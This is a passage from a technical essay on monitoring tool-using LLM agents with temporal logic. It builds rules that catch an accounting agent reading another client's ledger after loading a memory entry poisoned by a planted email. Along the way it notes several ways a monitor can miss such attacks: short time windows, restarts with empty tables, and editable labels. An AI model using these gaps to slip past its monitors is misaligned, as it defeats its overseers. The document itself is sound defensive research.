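These rules follow chains in the order the events arrive. Suppose the agent turns m17 into m18 and then m18 into m19, but a background process reports the second step first. When derive(m18, m19) arrives, m18 is not yet in the table, so m19 is never added. Zingg and colleagues have a longer rule that stores connected pairs and extends them at either end, so the order doesn't matter. It takes more storage, since a chain of 100 entries contains 4,950 pairs. It can also taint a clean entry, as it does with m19 if the agent actually copied m18 into m19 before the attacker's text got into m18. The short rule is the better choice if the firm trusts the order of its log.

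The other remedy is to have the harness copy labels, without changing the logic. When the agent writes an entry, the harness marks it as untrusted if any of its sources is marked untrusted. The log then contains write(s3, m18, untrusted), and R2 fires without recursion because each label already reflects the whole chain of sources. This is simpler and works with any MFOTL monitor, but the labels are fixed at the time of writing. If the firm discovers in May that an email it trusted in March was a forgery, someone has to find and relabel every entry derived from it. With the recursive rule, the firm can correct that one event and run the rule over the stored log again to find all those entries.

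Both remedies depend on knowing which earlier entries each entry was derived from. When a language model writes a new entry, its context may contain a dozen old ones, and the log doesn't show which of them it used. The cautious choice is to treat the new entry as derived from everything the session has loaded. In a system that loads its whole memory every time, one untrusted entry then taints everything the agent writes afterward. A harness that records only explicit links, such as a merge of two notes, taints far fewer entries but misses text that the model has paraphrased from its context.

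### R4: the read would not have happened without the entry

In R4, "cause" has its literal meaning. Let $\tau$ be the actual trace and $\tau_{-m}$ the trace that the same sessions would have produced if entry m had been missing from memory. R4 is violated if a cross-client read occurs in $\tau$ but not in $\tau_{-m}$. No formula about the events in $\tau$ alone can express this condition, because it also depends on $\tau_{-m}$, which was not recorded.

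The eight events don't show whether R4 was broken. Perhaps a partner asked for Acme's accounts, and m17 contained an instruction to fetch Birch's ledger. Or perhaps the partner asked for a joint report, and the agent loaded m17 only for the invoice format. Both cases produce the same events, but R4 is broken only in the first. Ferrando's condition implies that no monitor that receives only these events can give the right answer in both cases. Adding the partner's request to the trace would distinguish these two cases, but evidence about what the agent would have done without m17 has to come from another source, such as repeated runs with the entry removed.

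### Which rules forbid more

Every read that breaks R2 also breaks R3, and every read that breaks R3 also breaks R1. R4 is also narrower than R1, but it doesn't fit into this order. It covers harm from trusted notes and leaves out untrusted notes that had no effect. The table gives the verdicts for five situations in which an Acme session reads Birch's ledger, assuming the harness doesn't copy labels.

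| Situation | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joint report, no untrusted entry loaded | violation | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Joint report, m17 loaded but irrelevant | violation | violation | violation | allowed |
| m17 prompts the read | violation | violation | violation | violation |
| m18, derived from m17 and marked trusted, prompts the read | violation | allowed | violation | violation |
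| An honest colleague's mistaken note prompts the read | violation | allowed | allowed | violation |

R4 is right in all five rows, but it is the only one of the four that the firm cannot check from its log. R1 and R3 are each wrong in two rows, and R2 is wrong in three. Both of R1's errors are false alarms that make the firm review a harmless joint report. Given a good record of derivations, R3 raises only one of those false alarms, but it misses a real breach in the last row.

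### A time limit and a count

The firm may also want a partner's approval to cover several sessions, but not forever. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* has a rule of this type, export(o) ∧ ¬ONCE[0, 24] consent(o), which fires if nobody has consented to the export within the last 24 hours. In its test log, someone consents at hour 0. An export at hour 12 passes and one at hour 48 fires. A new consent at hour 50 then covers an export at hour 60. The formula contains no session variable, so a consent given in one session would also count in the next. For the accounting firm, the same pattern gives

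> cross(s, d, t, t′) ∧ ¬ONCE[0, 7 days] approve(t, t′)

where approve(Acme, Birch) means that a partner has allowed work for Acme to draw on Birch's books. The eight-event trace contains no approval, so this fires at event 7. But if a partner had approved a joint report five days before s2, the read would pass even if it was m17 that prompted it.

A shorter time limit makes the approval rule stricter but makes R2 looser. If the firm changes R2's inner condition to ONCE[0, 14 days] write(s′, m, untrusted), perhaps to save storage, the monitor checks only the 14 days before the load at event 6. The write happened 21 days before the load, so the rule no longer fires. An attacker could exploit this by planting a note about something the agent does only once a month.

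Counting rules catch behavior that looks acceptable in each session but not in total. Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues (2015), in *Monitoring of temporal first-order properties with aggregations*, extended MFOTL with operators for counts, sums and the like, modeled on those of the database language SQL. The firm could use one to limit how many sessions for one client read another client's data within 30 days:

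> (∃s, d. cross(s, d, t, t′)) ∧ (c ← CNT s; t, t′. ONCE[0, 30 days] ∃d. cross(s, d, t, t′)) ∧ c ≥ 3

The middle part of the formula counts the different values of s separately for each pair of clients and calls the result c. The formula fires when an Acme session reads Birch's data and at least three Acme sessions, including the current one, have done so in the past 30 days. In the eight-event trace, c is 1, so the formula doesn't fire. A count that reset with each session would never exceed 1.

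CNT counts distinct values rather than events, so five reads in one session count once, which is the intended result for this rule. A rule that limits the number of reads would need a serial number for each read. Otherwise, repeated reads of the same ledger in one session would count as one.

The firm also has to decide whether to count the agent's requests or its completed reads. InfoQ describes an example from AWS in which three transfers of $2,000 arrive at the same time. A rule that adds up completed transfers lets all three through, because none has settled when the monitor checks the next. Similarly, a rule that counts completed reads would let through three Acme sessions that request Birch's ledger at the same moment, so the rule should count requests.

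## Which temporal rules can a monitor decide from a finite history?

R1 to R3 apply to everything the accounting agent will ever do, but a monitor has only the events it has received so far. For some rules, one bad event is enough to establish a permanent violation. Others can never be decided from a finite history, because later events could always change the answer.

### Good prefixes, bad prefixes and three verdicts

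Just as a bad prefix breaks a rule whatever happens next, a good prefix is a finite trace that guarantees the rule whatever happens next. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2011), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, defined a monitor's three verdicts in these terms. For a finite trace $u$ and a formula $\varphi$,

$$[u \models \varphi] = \begin{cases} \text{true} & \text{if } u\sigma \models \varphi \text{ for every infinite continuation } \sigma \\ \text{false} & \text{if } u\sigma \not\models \varphi \text{ for every infinite continuation } \sigma \\ \text{inconclusive} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

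Some rules can produce all three. Suppose the partners must sign a data-sharing agreement, and the agent may not read across clients until they do:

> (no cross-client read) UNTIL sign

The verdict starts as inconclusive. It becomes false if the agent reads across clients before the partners sign. If the partners sign first, it becomes true, and the firm can switch this monitor off. True and false are both final, since every continuation of a bad prefix is also bad, and likewise for good prefixes.

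For propositional formulas, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart also show how to build the monitor. They construct one automaton that accepts the infinite traces obeying $\varphi$ and another that accepts those obeying $\neg\varphi$, then mark every state from which the automaton can still accept some infinite trace. As events arrive, the monitor tracks the states each automaton could be in. If none of the tracked states in the automaton for $\varphi$ is marked, no continuation can obey the rule, and the verdict is false. If none of those in the automaton for $\neg\varphi$ is marked, the verdict is true. The monitor's size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula in the worst case, but almost all the monitors for a standard collection of specification patterns had fewer than 100 states and transitions.

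### Why R1 and R2 can fail but never pass

R1 and R2 both have the form ALWAYS φ, where φ refers only to the present and the past. Every such rule is a safety property. Suppose an infinite trace breaks ALWAYS φ. Then φ is false at some event *i*. Its truth there depends only on the first *i* events, so any other trace that begins with the same *i* events also breaks the rule. Those events therefore form a bad prefix.

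A monitor can therefore catch every violation of R1 or R2 that appears in its trace. On the eight accounting events, both rules are inconclusive through event 6, because the agent could still close s2 without opening Birch's ledger. Both become false at event 7. The formal verdict then stays false forever, so it could not signal a second violation if the agent did the same thing again in July. Practical monitors instead re-evaluate the violation formula at each event, which gives the firm a new alarm for each new read.

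Neither rule has a good prefix. However well the agent has behaved, the firm could open another Acme session tomorrow in which the agent stores an untrusted entry, loads it and reads Birch's ledger, so the verdict after a year without incidents is the same as on the first day. The firm can report that no recorded event has broken either rule so far, but this is a weaker claim than that the agent obeys them.

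Information about the system can change this. Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta (2019) propose giving the monitor assumptions, such as a model from the system's design, and having it consider only the continuations they allow. Suppose the firm's only clients are Acme and Birch, and it permanently revokes the agent's access to Birch's books. If the monitor may assume that every later attempt to read those books will fail, no Acme session can break R1. If the firm also permanently revokes access to Acme's books, a trace with no violations becomes a good prefix, and the monitor returns true for R1. That verdict could be wrong if an administrator later issued a new credential.

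### A rule that no finite trace can settle

Now suppose the firm promises to erase a client's memory entries after the client leaves. Let stored(t, m) mean that a session for client t wrote entry m and nobody has erased it since. The promise is then

> ALWAYS ∀t, m. (depart(t) ∧ stored(t, m) → EVENTUALLY erase(m))

If Acme leaves while m17 is still in the store, a monitor can't report a violation, because the firm might erase m17 tomorrow. Once the firm erases it, the monitor still can't report success, because Birch might leave next year and its entries might never be erased. The same argument applies after any finite trace, so the verdict stays inconclusive forever. Amara, Foughali and colleagues (2026) use this argument in *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* to show that no monitor can decide whether "every request is eventually followed by a grant" holds.

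In 2006, Pnueli and Zaks gave a definition that separates such rules from the others. A rule is monitorable with respect to a finite trace $u$ if some finite continuation $v$ makes $uv$ a good or a bad prefix. On the usual reading, a rule is monitorable if this is possible after every finite trace:

$$\forall u\;\exists v:\ uv \text{ is a good prefix or a bad prefix.}$$

R1 is monitorable because a cross-client read could follow any trace. For the erasure rule, even the empty trace is *ugly*, which is what researchers call a finite trace that no continuation can make good or bad, so the rule is not monitorable.

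### Adding a deadline

The firm can repair the rule by promising to erase the entries within 30 days. In violation form, this is

> depart(t) ∧ stored(t, m) ∧ ¬EVENTUALLY[0, 30 days] erase(m)

If Acme leaves on June 1 and m17 stays in the store, the first event dated after July 1 completes a bad prefix. The rule has no good prefix, because another client can always leave. Amara and colleagues obtain the same result for requests and grants with a time limit.

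They also give a test that needs only the text of the formula. Once every ALWAYS and EVENTUALLY is rewritten using UNTIL and negation, the formula passes if every UNTIL without a time limit is under an odd number of negations. A monitor can catch all violations of a formula that passes. In the original erasure rule, ALWAYS becomes an UNTIL under one negation, as required, but the EVENTUALLY inside it becomes an UNTIL under two, so the rule fails the test. Adding the deadline gives the inner UNTIL a time limit, which exempts it, and the rule passes. Their logics have no variables over data, so the test covers the rule for one client and one entry at a time.

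All this depends on the trace's timestamps eventually passing every deadline. Amara and colleagues exclude traces whose events come at times 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, because such a trace can continue forever without reaching time 1, so later deadlines never expire. No real service behaves like that, but inactivity causes a similar problem. If the monitor gets the date only from timestamps on the agent's events, and the agent does nothing all summer, the monitor cannot detect that July 1 has passed. Adding a clock event to the trace every day solves this.

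The end of a log can cause the opposite error. *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) explains that MonPoly, a widely used MFOTL monitor, adds a final time point with the largest possible timestamp to its input. This lets it evaluate operators that refer to the future, assuming that nothing happens after the log ends. Given a log that stops on June 10, it would report m17 as overdue three weeks early. The firm can turn this off with a command-line option, and should do so for any log that is still growing.

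The tool also has to support time limits. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes a test on 18 simulated medical evacuations where the researchers' own monitor found violations at six points. At one of them, every clearance was in order and only the elapsed time was wrong. DejaVu did not flag that point because the researchers had to remove the time limits from its version of the rules. MonPoly could handle the complete rules.

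### A session ends, but the trace goes on

So far we have treated the trace as the beginning of an infinite one. Some monitors instead use a finite-trace semantics, in which the trace is complete and every formula is either true or false of it. For example, EVENTUALLY review is false if the trace ends without a review. Amara and colleagues note that monitorability is then no longer a problem, because every rule gets an answer.

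The firm can treat each session as a complete trace when a rule covers only one session. When s1 closes, nothing more can happen in it, so a monitor can decide whether somebody reviewed the email that the agent fetched. But the monitor can misjudge rules that span sessions. Events 5 to 8 don't include the write of m17, so the monitor would reach a final but mistaken verdict that s2 satisfies R2.

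Joining the sessions into one trace restores event 3, but the joined trace has no natural end. The firm could apply finite-trace semantics every night to the log so far, but the answers may change as the log grows. *From propositional to first-order monitoring* (Bauer, Küster and Vegliach, 2013) gives a minimal example in which *a* UNTIL *b* is false of a trace that contains only *a*'s and becomes true when a *b* arrives. Similarly, the erasure rule without a deadline would be false on the night after Acme leaves, true once the firm erases m17, and false again when Birch leaves.

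One response is to label such answers as provisional. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) describes a four-valued semantics that replaces "inconclusive" with "presumably true" and "presumably false". The erasure rule would be presumably false while an entry of a departed client remains, and presumably true otherwise. Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier (2010) proposed an alternative definition of monitorability, under which a rule is monitorable if the verdicts distinguish good executions from bad ones. The four-valued verdicts make the erasure rule monitorable by that definition, since they separate logs with pending erasures from logs without them. The firm can use the verdicts to see which logs still need erasures, but they don't establish a date on which it has broken its promise.

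For rules about single sessions, there is a way to get final answers from the joined trace. The monitor can wait for the session's end event and then look back:

> end(s) ∧ ((¬review(s)) SINCE fetch(s))

This rule fires if a session ends with a fetched email that nobody has reviewed since it was fetched. The requirement that somebody eventually reviews the email is now a past-time condition that the monitor checks at end(s), which makes the rule a safety property of the whole trace. The monitor never checks a session that crashes without an end event, so the harness should close abandoned sessions itself.

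### Monitorable does not mean that every violation is caught

Pnueli and Zaks's definition requires only that a final verdict remain possible. Suppose the firm combines R1 and a promise to erase m17 into one rule: no cross-client read ever happens, and the firm eventually erases m17. This rule is monitorable because a cross-client read could break it at any time. But if the agent never reads across clients and the firm never erases m17, the rule is broken and the monitor never reports it. Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues (2019), in *An Operational Guide to Monitorability*, use a rule of the same form, "failure never occurs and eventually success is reached", to show that definitions of monitorability differ. The rule is monitorable under Pnueli and Zaks's definition, but not under stricter ones such as Fred Schneider's.

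Amara and colleagues adopt the stricter standard, under which a monitor must detect either every violation of a rule or every way of satisfying it. This standard is more useful to a firm that wants to rely on its alarms. It also gives the firm a reason to write each promise as a separate formula, because combining them can obscure the fact that one of them can't be monitored.

A weaker definition of monitorability accepts some rules that the usual one rejects. Suppose a rule requires that either Acme signs a retention agreement before it leaves, or the firm keeps rerunning a cleanup job forever. If Acme signs in time, the rule is permanently satisfied. If it leaves without signing, the rule depends on an endless series of cleanups, which no finite history can confirm or rule out, so the trace has become ugly. The rule therefore fails the usual definition, but it passes the weaker one, which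 requires only that some finite trace lead to a verdict. Aceto and colleagues think the weaker definition is closer to what Pnueli and Zaks originally meant. Under it, monitoring such a rule is worthwhile until Acme leaves without signing, and the firm can then stop.

Robust temporal logic instead grades how badly a rule fails. It has five truth values for ALWAYS p, ranging from "p holds at every event" down to "p holds at no event". For the erasure rule, a monitor can exclude the lowest value as soon as it receives an event that isn't a departure. This counts as a verdict where the ordinary semantics gives none, but the firm learns nothing about m17 from it.

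### What changes when rules have variables

The automaton method for propositional rules relies on an algorithm that checks whether any infinite trace can still satisfy the formula. Bauer, Küster and Vegliach proved that no such algorithm exists for first-order temporal logic in general, even when quantifiers range only over the values in the current event. Their proof uses Post's correspondence problem. Given a set of tiles, each with one string on the top and another on the bottom, the problem is to decide whether some sequence of tiles, with repeats allowed, spells the same string along the top and bottom rows. No algorithm can do this for every set of tiles. A first-order temporal formula can encode the problem so that a trace is a bad prefix exactly when the tiles have no solution.

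No monitor can recognize every good and bad prefix of every first-order formula. Bauer, Küster and Vegliach built a sound but incomplete monitor. Its true and false verdicts are always correct, but it may remain inconclusive on a prefix that is already bad. Checking whether a finite trace satisfies a formula, without considering continuations, is still decidable, and is PSPACE-complete in their logic.

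R1 and R2 need only this easier check. The monitor evaluates a past-time formula on the events it already has. If the formula has not fired, the trace isn't a bad prefix, because the agent could behave harmlessly from then on. So no monitor could report a violation of either rule before the first event at which that rule fires.

### Checking R2 against MonPoly's restrictions

MonPoly accepts only a restricted set of formulas, which it can recognize from their syntax. Every future operator must have a time limit, so it rejects the erasure rule without a deadline. Like VeriMon, it also needs every table to be finite, which limits the use of negation and quantifiers. Database researchers call formulas that guarantee finite tables *safe-range*, or *safe*. Huerta y Munive warns against confusing this with a safety property, since a rule can be a safety property and still be written in a way that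 needs an infinite table.

In MonPoly's notation, with u for the ledger's owner and r for the session that wrote the entry, R2 is

```
read(s,d,u) AND (ONCE start(s,t)) AND (NOT t = u) AND
(EXISTS m. ONCE (load(s,m) AND
  (EXISTS r. ONCE write(r,m,"untrusted"))))
```

The formula meets the restrictions because it has no future operators and its only negation compares t and u, whose values come from *start* and *read*. MonPoly evaluates it from the inside out. The *write* condition gives a table containing m17, and joining that table with the load at event 6 gives (s2, m17). Dropping m leaves s2. At event 7, joining s2 with the read and with the session's client gives the row (s2, ledger, Birch, Acme). Acme and Birch differ, so MonPoly reports the row as a violation.

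A small change can make a rule unacceptable. Suppose the firm wants to record which partner p approved a cross-client read, and writes

> cross(s, d, t, t′) ∧ ¬ONCE[0, 7 days] approve(p, t, t′)

The table for this formula would have to list every possible p who did not approve the read, including people who don't exist. The firm means that no partner approved it, so the quantifier belongs inside the negation: ¬ONCE[0, 7 days] ∃p. approve(p, t, t′). Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu discuss a similar rule about managers who approve reports, and note that MonPoly can't do this rewriting automatically.

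This restriction comes from the finite tables and is not a limit on what a monitor can decide. The original 2008 method of Basin and colleagues can represent infinite tables as automata, which allows negation and quantifiers anywhere but is considerably slower. Separately, R3 needs recursive rules, which MonPoly's grammar lacks, so the firm would need VeriMon's extension or a harness that copies labels.

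The table lists the final verdicts that a monitor can reach while the service is running, without extra assumptions about the system. A rule is a *guarantee* if every trace that obeys it has a good prefix. R4 compares the actual trace with one that never happened, so these definitions don't apply to it.

| Rule | Class | Possible final verdicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R1: no cross-client reads | safety | violated |
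| R2: none after loading an untrusted entry | safety | violated |
| R3: the same, counting derived entries | safety | violated |
| R4: no read that the entry caused | not a rule about one trace | none |
| No cross-client read until the partners sign | guarantee | satisfied or violated |
| The firm eventually erases m17 | guarantee | satisfied |
| The firm eventually erases every departed client's entries | liveness, not monitorable | none |
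| The firm erases them within 30 days | safety, if time advances | violated |
| R1 and "the firm eventually erases m17" in one formula | neither safety nor guarantee | violated, but only by a cross-client read |
| Somebody reviews fetched email before the session ends | safety | violated |

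## How much must a cross-session monitor remember?

To check R2 at event 7, a monitor needs a fact from event 3, three weeks earlier. It could store every event and search the log each time, but storage and search time would grow for as long as the service runs. Thati and Rosu (2005) argue that a procedure that must store the whole trace isn't a monitoring procedure. Monitoring algorithms instead keep a summary of the past and update it at each event. The size of that summary depends on the rule.

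### Propositional rules need a fixed number of bits

The algorithm of Havelund and Roşu evaluates every past operator one event at a time, as in the earlier ONCE example. The formula p SINCE q is true now exactly when q is true now, or p is true now and p SINCE q was true at the previous event. The algorithm keeps two arrays of bits, *pre* for the previous event and *now* for the current one, each with one bit per subformula. At each event it fills *now*, starting with the smallest subformulas, and reports a violation if the bit for the whole formula is 0. Then it copies *now* into *pre*.

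The payment rule with revocable approvals, pay → ((not revoke) SINCE approve), has six subformulas, counting the rule itself. Here are the most important bits of *now* for a short trace.

| Event | pay | revoke | approve | (not revoke) SINCE approve | whole rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| approve | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| read | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| revoke | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| pay | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

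At *read*, the SINCE bit stays 1 because it was 1 before and nobody has revoked the approval. The *revoke* event sets it to 0, so the payment breaks the rule. The two arrays take 12 bits in total, however long the trace is.

Future operators can require much more memory, because the automaton method from the previous section has a doubly exponential worst case. The automaton may be exponentially larger than the formula, and the monitor may need a state for each set of states that the automaton could be in. In practice, the monitors tend to be small. Of the 97 specification patterns that Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart tried, 43 gave a monitor with a single state that always output "inconclusive". For the other 54, the number of states was roughly the length of the formula. R1 to R3 avoid the problem because they use only past operators.

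### First-order rules need tables

When a rule has variables, the monitor needs a table for each subformula, listing the values that make it true. One bit per subformula isn't enough, because ONCE write(s′, m, untrusted) may be true for m17 and false for m18. Chomicki (1995) developed this idea in *Efficient checking of temporal integrity constraints using bounded history encoding*, for databases whose rules refer to earlier contents. The method adds an auxiliary table to the current database for each temporal subformula, updates these tables at each change, and doesn't store the earlier contents.

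Toman's *Logical Data Expiration* uses the example of a query for students who have been the teaching assistant for the same class at least twice. One table lists every pair of a student and a class so far, and another lists the students who have repeated a class. After John has assisted with the same class twice, he is in both tables, so assisting with it a third time adds nothing to either.

MonPoly's algorithm, which Basin and colleagues published in 2008, also builds a table for each temporal subformula, so the way the firm writes R2 affects how much the monitor stores. In the version from the previous section, the inner ONCE stores pairs of an entry and the session that wrote it, and the outer ONCE stores pairs of a session and an entry that it loaded. R2 never uses the second half of either pair. The firm can move both quantifiers inside their ONCE operators without changing the meaning:

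> cross(s, d, t, t′) ∧ ONCE ∃m. (load(s, m) ∧ ONCE ∃s′. write(s′, m, untrusted))

Now the inner ONCE stores only entries, and the outer ONCE stores only sessions. This greatly reduces storage for a system like HERMES, which loads its whole memory every session. If 10,000 sessions each load 2,000 untrusted entries, the first version stores 20 million pairs for the outer ONCE, and the second stores 10,000 sessions.

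On the accounting trace, the tables change at four events.

| After event | Untrusted entries | Sessions that loaded one | Client of each session |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1: start(s1, Acme) | none | none | (s1, Acme) |
| 3: write(s1, m17, untrusted) | m17 | none | (s1, Acme) |
| 5: start(s2, Acme) | m17 | none | (s1, Acme), (s2, Acme) |
| 6: load(s2, m17) | m17 | s2 | (s1, Acme), (s2, Acme) |

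At event 7, the monitor looks up s2 in the last two columns and R2 fires. Harmless reads between events 6 and 7 would not have added a row, even if there had been ten thousand of them.

Basin and colleagues prove a general version of this. Their monitor stores an amount of data that is at most polynomial in the number of distinct values in the trace, and the exponent is the number of columns in the widest table. The bound doesn't depend on how long the monitor has been running. The proof assumes a limit on how many positions in the trace share one timestamp, because otherwise a monitor checking a formula with future operators may have to wait on arbitrarily many positions at once.

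The theorem rules out growth from repeated values, but every session and memory entry at the accounting firm has a new identifier, so the number of distinct values grows almost as fast as the log. The tables will stop growing only if the monitor can also delete rows.

DejaVu builds its binary decision diagrams by numbering values as they arrive and writing each number in binary. A diagram tests one bit at a time and merges identical branches. If entries 0 to 4,999,999 are all untrusted, a few dozen nodes can represent the set, but an irregular set may need several hundred thousand. DejaVu also needs a lookup table with a row mapping each identifier to its number, so the diagrams save little memory for a rule like R2 that stores single identifiers. They help more with tables that have several columns.

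### Storage for R2 and R3

Suppose, for illustration, that a large accounting service has 5 million live memory entries and that its monitor uses 32 bytes for each one: 16 for the identifier and 16 for the origin label, the time of writing and the overhead of the table. The total is

$$5{,}000{,}000 \times 32\ \text{bytes} = 160\ \text{MB},$$

which fits easily in a server's working memory. If 10,000 sessions are open and each also takes 32 bytes, they add 0.32 MB. A log of a billion events at 200 bytes each would take 200 GB.

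The monitor only has to remember one origin label per entry and one flag per session, because nothing else in the history can affect a later verdict. It must also be able to look up each session's client. An untrusted write sets the entry's label, and loading a labeled entry sets the session's flag. R2 fires when a flagged session reads another client's data.

The monitor must also store the labels. Suppose two histories leave different sets of untrusted entries, and m is untrusted in only one of them. If a new Acme session now loads m and reads Birch's ledger, R2 fires after one history but not the other. A correct monitor must therefore be in different states after the two histories. There are $2^N$ possible sets of untrusted entries among *N* entries, so any monitor for R2 needs at least *N* bits, or 625 kB for 5 million entries. Identifiers take up most of the 160 MB. The firm could avoid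 storing them twice by keeping each label in the memory store and having the harness copy it into the load event. The monitor would then need only the session data, but anyone who could edit the labels could disable the rule.

R3 also counts entries derived from untrusted ones, but it needs no more memory than R2. The recursive predicate tainted(m) has one column, and on derive(m17, m18) the monitor copies the label from m17 to m18, so it doesn't have to store the whole derivation tree. Toman shows that recursive rules keep the same kind of space bound as ordinary past-time rules, as long as each rule refers to itself only at earlier events, as R3 does.

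Storage grows much faster if the firm stores each entry's full set of ancestors. A chain of *n* entries, each derived from the one before, has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 entry-ancestor pairs. At 32 bytes per pair, a chain of 10,000 entries takes about 1.6 GB, and a single chain of 5 million would take about 400 TB. Chains that long are unlikely. If each of the 5 million entries had 20 ancestors, the sets would take 3.2 GB.

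The labels are enough to detect a violation of R3, but they don't identify the email at the start of the chain. If an email turns out to be forged, the firm can use full ancestor sets to find the affected entries without going through the stored log again. The monitor can save space by storing only each entry's direct parents and following the links when somebody asks. With two parents per entry, that takes 320 MB. However, a harness that treats each new entry as derived from everything the session loaded, as a precaution, could record 2,000 parents for one note. It can avoid this by linking the note to its session and storing one list of what the session loaded.

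### What a monitor can delete

Time limits are the simplest way to keep tables small. For a subformula β SINCE γ with a time limit *d*, MonPoly's algorithm stores each row $a$ with an age $y$, the time since γ was true of it. Let $\tau_i$ be the timestamp of event *i*, and let $\beta_i$ and $\gamma_i$ be the rows that satisfy β and γ at that event. The new table is

$$r_i = \{(a,0) : a \in \gamma_i\}\ \cup\ \{(a,\,y+\tau_i-\tau_{i-1}) : (a,y)\in r_{i-1},\ a\in\beta_i,\ y+\tau_i-\tau_{i-1}<d\}.$$

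The first part adds new rows at age 0. The second part makes the old rows older and deletes any that have reached *d* or no longer satisfy β. ONCE is the case where β is always true.

If the firm limits R2's inner condition to writes in the last 24 hours, the monitor adds m17 to the table at event 3 with age 0 and deletes it 504 hours later, at event 5. R2 then misses the attack, as it did with the 14-day limit.

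If agents write 100,000 entries a day, the 24-hour table takes 3.2 MB. That saves the firm about 157 MB, which is hardly worth losing the ability to detect the attack it was worried about. A 24-hour limit on the *outer* ONCE is much safer, because it covers the time between the load and the read, which both happen in s2. An attack could get past it only if the load and the read were more than a day apart.

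A better reason to delete m17's label is that m17 itself is gone. MonPoly can't infer this from R2, which doesn't mention deletion, so the firm has to add it to the inner condition:

> (¬erase(m)) SINCE (∃s′. write(s′, m, untrusted))

When somebody erases m17, its row disappears. If this happens between events 6 and 7, the flag on s2 remains and R2 still fires, as it should, because the agent has already read the note. If the store keeps old versions and someone restores m17, the harness must report the restoration as a new write with the old label.

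Similarly, the monitor can delete a session's flag and client when the session ends. But some memory managers write entries after the session closes. If the harness labels those entries with the session's flag, the monitor must keep the flag until they arrive.

Some tools automatically detect what they can delete. Monitors for Java programs often create a separate monitor instance for each combination of objects. *Garbage Collection for Monitoring Parametric Properties* (Jin, Meredith and colleagues, 2011) describes the number of instances as theoretically unbounded and usually enormous in practice. According to Jin, Meredith and colleagues (2012), their tool JavaMOP removes an instance when Java's garbage collector has reclaimed an object that a violation would require. The reclaimed object can't appear in the trace again, so that violation can no longer occur.

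Reger (2017), in *A Story of Parametric Trace Slicing, Garbage and Static Analysis*, points out a second use of this information. If a rule requires something to happen to an object eventually, and the object disappears first, the monitor can report a violation. For example, if the accounting firm requires somebody to review each fetched email eventually, the monitor could report a violation when the mail server permanently deletes an unreviewed one. But agent memory has no garbage collector to guarantee that an object will never be used again. An identifier such as m17 is just text that could return from a backup or an export, so the monitor depends on accurate reports of deletion.

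DejaVu searches its own tables for values it no longer needs. Havelund and Peled let it reclaim a value once it becomes interchangeable with one that has never appeared. Under the repaired version of R2, m17 meets this condition when a partner replaces it with a clean note. The label disappears, and DejaVu can reuse m17's number for another entry.

Toman distinguishes between deleting a value because it can't affect any future answer and deleting it because another stored value gives the same answer. The second reason allowed R2 to store a flag for each session instead of a list of the entries the session had loaded. No general method can find every unnecessary value, though. Such a method would store nothing for a formula that can never fire, so it could be used to identify all such formulas, which is an undecidable problem in first-order logic.

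### Measured speed and memory

Hublet, Basin and Krstić, in *Real-time Policy Enforcement with Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, measured the speed of MonPoly and EnfPoly, an extension of MonPoly that can also suppress or trigger actions. On a laptop processor, the average processing time was under 0.1 milliseconds per event, and usually under 0.01. At 0.1 milliseconds per event, a monitor could handle 10,000 events per second. A service with 1,000 open sessions, each making one tool call a second, would use about a tenth of that capacity.

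Both tools' memory use stayed constant during individual runs. In a separate test with three propositional rules and traces of 50,000 positions, EnfPoly's memory use also stayed constant, while the memory use of GREP, an older tool, grew linearly with the trace.

These results are encouraging about speed, but they don't test the storage estimate for R2. The first-order formulas were random and used three kinds of events, each with one argument, and the traces had only 1,000 timestamps. The arguments came from a fixed range of numbers, so the tables couldn't keep growing as they would in a service that creates new identifiers all day. A test with millions of live entries would be more informative. It is also unclear whether DejaVu would do better, since Huerta y Munive considers the two approaches' performance hard to compare in general.

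### Restarts and changed rules

If a monitor crashes between events 4 and 5 and restarts with empty tables, R2 doesn't fire, just as it wouldn't if the monitor had started with s2. When Havelund and Roşu's algorithm starts in the middle of an execution, it has to assume something about the past. Their "best guess" is that the system was stationary, meaning that its state before the first event was the same as at that event. This is reasonable for a gate that was probably already up, but it amounts to assuming that no earlier memory write happened.

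After a crash, the firm can replay the whole log, which may be slow and requires keeping the log forever. Or it can save the monitor's tables regularly, reload the latest copy and replay only the events since then. Saving too often slows the monitor down. When Hublet and colleagues used plain MonPoly to block actions, they had to save its complete state around every step. EnfPoly was 4 to 20 times faster, mostly because it avoids this. At the accounting service, copying 160 MB once an hour would add little overhead, if the log keeps at least the last hour of events.

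If neither a saved copy nor the full log is available, the firm can use the stricter form of R2, which treats as suspect any entry that has no trusted write on record.

Changing a rule causes a similar problem, since a monitor can't recover data it has deleted. In Toman's example, a system that stores its last five states and is then told to keep ten needs five more time steps to complete the longer history. If the firm extends a 14-day limit on memory writes to 30 days, the monitor needs 16 days to catch up, unless the firm can replay an older log. The firm also needs the log to apply a new rule to past events if the rule depends on a fact that no table contains, such as which partner approved a read.

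### The monitor holds several clients' data

A monitor for cross-client reads has to process events about both Acme and Birch, so its state mixes data the firm is supposed to keep apart. When R2 fires at event 7, the alarm contains the row (s2, ledger, Birch, Acme). If the firm forwarded this alarm to Acme, Acme would learn that Birch is also a client. Anyone who broke into the monitor could learn who the firm's clients are and when the firm works for them.

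The monitor doesn't need the text of any note or ledger, and R2 only checks whether identifiers match. The harness can therefore replace names such as Acme and m17 with keyed hashes, which are codes that no one can reproduce without a secret key. The codes wouldn't directly reveal the names to an intruder, who could still count each client's sessions and link events that share a code.

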